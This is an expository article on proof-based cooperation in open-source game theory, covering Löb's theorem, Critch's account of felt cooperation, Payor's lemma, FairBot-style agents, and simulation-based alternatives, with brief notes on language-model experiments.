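Critch finds one case ambiguous between Löbian cooperation and tit-for-tat. Suppose he wants to be slightly nicer to Bob than Bob is to him. Bob's niceness is 5 out of 10, so Critch raises his own to 6, Bob responds with 7, and so on until both reach 10. Critch is being nice because he expects Bob to keep being nice, which is Löbian, but he bases that expectation on Bob's past behaviour, as in tit-for-tat. He thinks both processes could run at once.

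A third explanation starts from the human ability to infer other people's hidden mental states, which tit-for-tat lacks, as in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025). On such an account, Bob's kindness is evidence about what he wants, and one can respond to it without any self-referential thought. Most of Critch's evidence is ambiguous between these explanations, because friends and family have long histories with each other.

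### Whether people follow the rules for □

Critch and colleagues had listed in 2022 what a reasoner needs for the bounded version of the theorem to apply: a language that can express numbers and computable functions, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and a way to represent those derivations and the resources they require. They argued that any highly general intelligence is likely to have these abilities, since adding them makes a weaker reasoner more powerful. People meet these requirements when they work with pencil and paper, but it is less clear that their gut feelings about a group do.

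Necessitation would mean that whenever someone reaches a conclusion, they can notice that it checks out. This seems the easiest rule to satisfy, although people often hold beliefs that they never examine. Distributivity would mean that if "X implies Y" checks out and X checks out, so does Y. Harman's point applies again here, since someone who feels uneasy about Y may start to doubt X. Internal necessitation would mean that when a feeling checks out, the fact that it checks out also checks out. Critch's example contains no feeling for this rule. The proof uses the rule at L1, but Critch goes straight to L4, remarking that there isn't much to Ψ.

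Critch made almost the same remark about Ψ three weeks earlier in *Löb's Lemma*, as a comment on the mathematics, which is a reason to suspect that he knew the proof and then found feelings to fit it. He also describes the logical steps as unconscious and says that he is speculating about them. He can notice by introspection that he became more optimistic, but not that his mind combined □Ψ→□p with □p→p.

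The bigger difficulty is that □ stands for one person's check, while p is about everyone. Two FairBots both rely on PA, so a proof available to one is available to the other. In a group, I may cooperate because cooperation checks out for me, but that gives you no reason to cooperate unless it checks out for you too. Critch fills this gap with the belief that the others work the same way and the hope that the group can "get into a good vibe", while the cooperative affidavit uses a document that both sides read.

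The probabilistic version of DUPOC shows that such reasoning can work even if nobody is certain. But the guarantee of cooperation weakens as the group grows. If each of n people cooperates with probability q, the chance that all of them do is at least 1−n(1−q). For six friends who are each 90% likely to cooperate, that chance could be as low as 40%.

People are also much harder to read than programs. Levine notes that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) treat access to source code as the limiting case of the partial information real agents normally have about each other.

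### Alice, Bob and a possible experiment

A LessWrong writer accepted the mathematics but denied that it applies to people. He imagined two opponents, Alice, who cooperates only if she knows that you will, and Bob, who defects only if he knows that you will. He would rather play against Bob, and thought that two Bobs would cooperate more often than two Alices. But Alice follows DUPOC's rule and Bob follows CUPOD's, and the theorem shows that with large enough limits, two DUPOC programs cooperate and two CUPOD programs defect.

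An experiment could test this disagreement using people who cooperate when they are sure the other player will, and otherwise defect. It would pair strangers for a single game and tell both players that they both follow this rule. They have no shared history, so any expectation of cooperation has to come from the rule itself. Löbian reasoners would cooperate. People who merely act on expectations would have none to act on, and would probably defect. A second experiment would do the same with people like Bob, who should defect if they reason in a Löbian way.

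One could also tell only one player in each pair about the rule. The other player would then have no basis for the argument, so a Löbian reasoner who knew this should stop cooperating. A positive result would not show that people think of anything like Ψ, since a different argument could lead to the same choices. But it would rule out the simplest alternative, that people already had their expectations before the experiment.

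Critch cites no experiment like this. The nearest evidence is the informal poll in which nearly all the computer scientists wrongly expected two DUPOCs to defect. That result counts against the idea that people find the argument easily when they think it through, but the respondents were judging programs rather than deciding how to treat a friend.

### What is known about self-fulfilling expectations

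The evidence for the functional kind is much better. In their 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues cite work on self-fulfilling prophecies in several fields. Social psychologists have studied how stereotypes can produce the behaviour people expect, and education researchers have studied how teachers' expectations affect students.

In a 1970 paper they cite, the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski reported that competitive players in the Prisoner's Dilemma tended to expect everyone to compete. When these players competed, cooperative partners began to compete as well, which seemed to confirm the expectation. But the players played each other repeatedly, so the partners may just have been reacting to earlier moves.

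A single-round experiment by the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, published in 2001, avoids this problem. People in groups of four could keep their tokens or put them into a project that benefited everyone in the group. Each person stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing no matter what the others did.

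Many people do cooperate on condition that others do. But these people typically gave somewhat less than the others' average, which can be enough to break the self-fulfilling loop. Suppose everyone gives 90% of what they expect the others to give. An expectation of 20 tokens leads to contributions of 18, and an expectation of 18 leads to 16.2, so the only expectation that comes true is zero.

Economists have also argued that currency crises, debt crises and credit freezes can be self-fulfilling. According to Critch and colleagues, the economists' models usually involve repeated interaction, or assume an equilibrium without specifying how the players know each other's strategies. Open-source game theory specifies this and doesn't need repetition. Critch and colleagues also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who thought it very difficult to distinguish crises that need not have happened from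 those that reasonable concerns had made inevitable. It is similarly hard to tell whether friends cooperate because they expect to or because they would have cooperated anyway.

Currency crises also show a limit of the analogy. Whether a currency collapses may depend on whether investors expect it to. If p is "the currency will collapse", then □p→p and □(not p)→(not p) both look true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that proved both conditionals would also prove both p and not p, so no consistent system can prove them both. The same problem arises with friends who return whatever treatment they expect, because mistrust can be as self-fulfilling as trust.

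A commenter in the discussion of Alice and Bob considered a program that looks for proofs of both cooperation and defection. Against a copy of itself, the program cooperates or defects depending on which kind of proof it acts on first. In Critch's example, the wholesome feeling of the group seems to determine which expectation comes first, and Löb's theorem doesn't explain that feeling.

### Reception and language models

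By June 2026 the post on emotional processing had 23 points on LessWrong and no comments, so nobody had challenged Critch's percentages there. The party invitation had 23 points and eight comments. His next post on the subject, in February 2023, had 136 points and 34 comments. Readers were evidently more interested in a new proof of cooperation than in his account of feelings.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another LessWrong writer, made a similar but broader conjecture, for which he reports no measurements. He thinks it plausible that much real-world cooperation is approximately Löbian, and that ordinary incentives explain less of it than people assume. He expects the effect to be strongest between agents that resemble each other or have access to each other's blueprints. He says two different people fit this description only very roughly, one person at different times fits it better, and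 artificial minds fit it better still because people can copy them.

In the party post, Critch thought that AI systems reasoning in natural language would plausibly soon be able to complete such arguments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time, even without comments or informative class names. But this task isn't circular, since an unconditional cooperator doesn't predict anything. When models wrote and revised their own programs, the programs inspected the opponent's code mostly at first, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which Critch excludes. No program used formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies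 for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem, but the derivation is part of the paper's theory, not something a model did. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defect in single-round games. They cooperate more when told that they are similar to their opponent, but it makes little difference whether the similarity score is meaningful or random. None of these experiments tests whether two models that each cooperate only if they expect the other to would reason their way to cooperation.

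## From February 2023: cooperation proved without Löb's theorem

On 5 February 2023, Critch posted *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which proves that a group of agents will cooperate. The proof depends on a lemma by James Payor and uses neither Löb's theorem nor the sentence Ψ.

**Payor's lemma.** If ⊢ □(□p→p)→p, then ⊢ p.

- (P1) ⊢ p→(□p→p), a tautology.
- (P2) ⊢ □p→□(□p→p), from P1 by necessitation and distributivity.
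- (P3) ⊢ □(□p→p)→p, by assumption.
- (P4) ⊢ □p→p, from P2 and P3.
- (P5) ⊢ □(□p→p), from P4 by necessitation.
- (P6) ⊢ p, from P3 and P5.

Line P4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so one could finish the proof by applying the theorem. Payor's lemma doesn't need the theorem because P3 assumes more than Löb's theorem does. P3 guarantees p given a proof of □p→p, which P4 provides, whereas Löb's assumption guarantees p only given a proof of p itself.

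Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof of cooperation that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The version of Löb's proof given earlier takes ten lines, so the ratio depends on how the steps are divided. But those ten lines assume that Ψ exists, and Payor's proof doesn't need Ψ.

The lemma also requires less of the logic than Löb's theorem does, since its proof doesn't use internal necessitation. According to yudhister (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, it holds in every normal modal logic, i.e. every logic whose □ obeys at least necessitation and distributivity. Some of these logics can prove □p→p for every p, so adding Löb's theorem would let them prove everything, as in the party invitation. Payor's lemma is harmless in these logics but also useless, because □(□p→p) is then provable by necessitation, which makes the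 lemma's assumption equivalent to p.

Payor's proof doesn't solve the open problem of November 2022. Critch had wanted a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole, and no line of Payor's proof refers to the whole proof. The lemma also can't be used by someone who knows only □p→p. The self-reference is now in the agents, which act on proofs about their own behaviour.

### A group that checks itself

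Critch states his theorem for three agents. Let A, B and C be the sentences that the first, second and third agent cooperate, and let p be "A and B and C". Each agent has its own proof system, which contains at least PA. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in the three systems, and □ for provability in all of them. Suppose that

> ⊢ □₁(□p→p)→A
>
> ⊢ □₂(□p→p)→B
>
> ⊢ □₃(□p→p)→C

Then ⊢ p. Together, the three conditions mean that if all three systems prove □p→p, all three agents cooperate. This is P3, and the combined □ obeys necessitation and distributivity because each system's □ does.

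A month later, Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, put the argument into words. He reads □p as "the group verifies that it will cooperate", and □p→p as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it actually will. This can fail, because a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand their own group. The assumption P3 is that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy. The proof then goes as follows:

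- If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy (P1), so if it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy (P2).
- Verified trustworthiness leads to cooperation (P3), so verified cooperation does too. The group is therefore trustworthy (P4).
- This reasoning has verified that it is trustworthy (P5), so it cooperates (P6).

This is far easier to follow than the sequence of feelings in Critch's January post, because every line is about the group rather than a strange sentence. But "trustworthy" has a weaker meaning here than usual. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so a group that never verifies its cooperation counts as trustworthy even if every member plans to defect.

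One reader of the February post noticed that the agents would cooperate if they could prove that no proof of cooperation exists. The reader called this property self-destructive and asked why any agent would adopt it. Payor answered that the case never arises, because of Löb's theorem. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that proves a statement is unprovable also proves its own consistency, which a consistent system like PA cannot do.

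So Löb's theorem is still needed to show that the agents are safe. If one member always defects, p is false, and only Löb's theorem or Gödel's second incompleteness theorem guarantees that the others won't prove □p→p and cooperate anyway. Human groups have no such guarantee. The members of a quarrelling committee may be certain that they will never verify their cooperation, and if they followed Critch's rule literally, they would therefore cooperate.

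### Two rules for the same pair

The difference from FairBot is clearest with two agents, where A and B again mean that the first and second agent cooperate:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot's rule | A↔□B | B↔□A |
| Payor-style rule | A↔□(□A→B) | B↔□(□B→A) |

A FairBot looks for a proof that the other agent cooperates. With the Payor-style rule, an agent looks for a proof that the other would cooperate if there were a proof of its own cooperation. For two FairBots, the proof of cooperation needs Löb's theorem. For the second pair, three steps are enough:

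1. ⊢ A→(□B→A) is a tautology, so ⊢ □A→□(□B→A).
2. The right-hand side is the second agent's condition for cooperating, so ⊢ □A→B.
3. By necessitation, ⊢ □(□A→B). This is the first agent's condition, so ⊢ A, and ⊢ B follows from step 2.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) explains this in terms of betrayal. Bob betrays Alice if he defects even though there is a proof that she cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if they can't rule out that the other will betray them. If Bob is fair and there is a proof that Alice cooperates, he can rule out that she will betray him, so he cooperates. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. Alice knows that Bob is fair, so she cooperates.

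Payor got to the rule by asking what Alice should do when she sees that Bob's decision depends on his prediction of hers. He didn't want her to think about Bob thinking about her, and so on. Her choice determines what Bob will find when he checks, so she can suppose that he finds cooperation and ask what he does then. Payor dislikes the Löbian argument because he wants agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it.

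Yet the two rules lead to the same choices. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor showed that an agent with the new rule cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does:

- A is equivalent to a statement of the form □X, so internal necessitation gives ⊢ A→□A and then ⊢ A→□□A.
- Distributivity turns the agent's condition, □(□A→B), into □□A→□B. Therefore ⊢ A→□B.
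- In the other direction, ⊢ □B→□(□A→B), because B implies □A→B. Therefore ⊢ □B→A.

This is FairBot's rule, so nobody can exploit this agent either. Proving the converse, that every FairBot satisfies Payor's rule, requires Löb's theorem. Payor's rule makes cooperation easier to prove without changing which opponents an agent cooperates with, at least when proofs can be any length.

*Is there only one FairBot* (2026) asks whether every simple program of this kind that cooperates with itself and can't be exploited is just FairBot written differently. A commenter found a counterexample, A↔□□B, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves the opponent will cooperate. PrudentBot, a more selective program designed by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with FairBot but defects against the counterexample.

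### Possible worlds

Another reader of the February post proved the lemma with a Kripke frame, which is a set of possible worlds with arrows between some of them. The sentence □p is true in a world if p is true in every world its arrows lead to.

Suppose □(□p→p)→p is true in every world, but p is false in some world u. Then □(□p→p) is false in u, so an arrow leads from u to a world v where □p is true and p is false. Because p is false in v, the same reasoning gives an arrow from v to a world w where p is false. But □p is true in v, so p is true in w. This is a contradiction, so p is true in every world.

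*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) applies the method to two agents and treats each arrow as a step into someone's imagination. Suppose Alice defects. By her rule, there is an imagined situation in which Bob defects despite a proof that she cooperates. Bob follows the same rule, so in that situation he must be able to imagine one in which Alice defects despite a proof that he cooperates. But he already has a proof that she cooperates, so he cannot imagine her defecting.

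The argument goes two worlds deep. The post's author had earlier tried to prove that two ordinary FairBots cooperate in this way, and had to introduce Ψ and go four worlds deep. Two felt like the right number to the author, because people thinking about such problems imagine someone imagining them but rarely go much further. But the rules are equivalent, so the depth measures how hard the proof is, not how hard the game is. The author later made a similar point in the comments, saying that one can use Löb's theorem once to prove the equivalence and then work out matches without it.

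The comments also revealed that Critch had not tried the rule against a program that always defects. He was surprised that PA can't prove the agent will defect in return. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including whatever triggers cooperation, so proving that the agent defects requires assuming that PA is consistent.

Because of this, the author's attempt at a better PrudentBot failed. The new program would cooperate only if its opponent cooperates when given a proof of the program's cooperation and defects when given a proof of its defection. FairBot should pass both tests, but confirming the second requires a proof in PA that FairBot defects, which is impossible without assuming that PA is consistent. The new program therefore defects against FairBot. The original PrudentBot avoids this problem by making one of its checks in a stronger system, PA plus the statement that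 PA is consistent.

### What remains of Löb's theorem

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) describes five related ways for agents to cooperate. In the first, one agent looks for a proof of A→B, and the other cooperates if it can prove A. This works only if the second agent knows that the first never cooperates without a proof. Replacing A→B with □A→B removes that requirement and gives the Payor-style rule. In a larger group, each member can ask what would happen if everyone else could tell that they cooperate. One then proves cooperation by removing one member at a time until only two are left.

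In the last construction, a leader or process that everyone can inspect makes the decision. The leader or process activates only after verifying that doing so will make everyone cooperate. Payor found this the cleanest version for groups but didn't clearly prefer it, because a group that relies on one process is easier to manipulate when the verification is careless.

At the end of the post, Payor noticed that the mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". He had hoped his constructions would cover cases that the theorem doesn't, and was now confused about why they would. He showed that the same method proves the theorem itself, starting from the assumption ⊢ □p→p and a sentence X with ⊢ X↔□(X→p).

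- ⊢ X→(□X→□p), by distributivity.
- ⊢ X→□X, by internal necessitation, so ⊢ X→□p.
- ⊢ X→p, by the assumption.
- ⊢ □(X→p), by necessitation. This is X, so ⊢ X and therefore ⊢ p.

The correspondence is exact. Since X is equivalent to □(X→p), the sentence X→p amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then p", which is Ψ, and X is □Ψ. Payor had therefore rediscovered the usual proof. When agents satisfy only □p→p, the loop still has to be built by adding a sentence such as Ψ. Payor's lemma avoids this step because the agents' own rule already contains the loop. In a later note, Payor wrote that he thought his constructions were better founded than the Löbian approach but could not yet explain why.

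### Shorter proofs and uncertain agents

All of these constructions allow proofs of any length. In a comment, Critch suggested a bounded version, but said he had not written out the calculations precisely. He thought that if a short proof shows that p is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of p would make p true", then p has a proof of medium length. Payor suggested an agent that searches through longer and longer proofs and assumes that its own cooperation takes only a fixed number of extra steps to prove. He expected two such agents to cooperate if both their limits are large enough, but did not give a proof. Critch's 2019 theorem, the basis for DUPOC's cooperation with itself, was already a fully proved result for proofs of bounded length.

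The lemma is more promising for reasoning under uncertainty. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page describes the hope that the lemma, unlike Löb's theorem, has a probabilistic version. Suppose □p means that p has a probability of at least 90%. Distributivity then fails, because x→y and x can each have a probability of 90% while y has only 80%. The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on distributivity at L3. Payor's proof needs only a weaker rule, at P2: if PA proves x→y, then □x implies □y. This rule still holds, because y is then at least as probable as x.

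The argument about P2 is sound, but the agents would still need a consistent theory that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on such theories, raised the possibility of a probabilistic lemma in March 2023. With Demski as a mentor, yudhister developed the idea in a November 2023 post and applied it to groups whose members cooperate when a probability passes a threshold. In October 2024, yudhister added a correction to the post, calling its framing "somewhat confused" but standing by some of its core intuitions. Demski returned to the comparison between Payor and Löb in November 2025.

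### Simulation instead of proof

Agents can also avoid Löb's theorem by not using proofs. In 2019, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two copies of the program meet, each simulates the other until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each program up the chain then copies that move, so both cooperate.

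If ε is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average, but an unconditional defector exploits the program in one game out of 20. With the payoffs used earlier, the defector averages 1.1, still much less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) calls such programs more practical than proof-based ones, but finds that Oesterheld's doesn't generally work with three or more players. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, which each simulate two more, so the simulations may never end unless ε is at least one half. The paper generalises Oesterheld's program and obtains a much wider range of equilibria, especially when the players share a source of random numbers, which Critch's three-agent theorem doesn't need.

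The two methods are compatible. Suppose an agent with the Payor-style rule meets Oesterheld's program, and let B mean that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate. Oesterheld's program copies the agent's move whenever it simulates, so B is equivalent to A. The agent's rule then becomes A↔□(□A→A), which satisfies the assumption of Payor's lemma, so both cooperate. But to simulate the agent, Oesterheld's program has to run the agent's entire proof search.

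Critch thinks arguments generally take less computation than nested simulations. He made this case with colleagues in 2022 and again in *Acausal normalcy* (March 2023), a post about agents that have no contact and can only reason about each other. He is right about checking an argument, since six lines replace any number of nested simulations. But finding the argument by blind search can take far longer than simulating. Oesterheld's program needs only about 20 runs and no insight into its opponent.

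Programmers with little computing power may use neither method. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many entrants just searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that this made sense, since a string doesn't guarantee what a program will do, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing.
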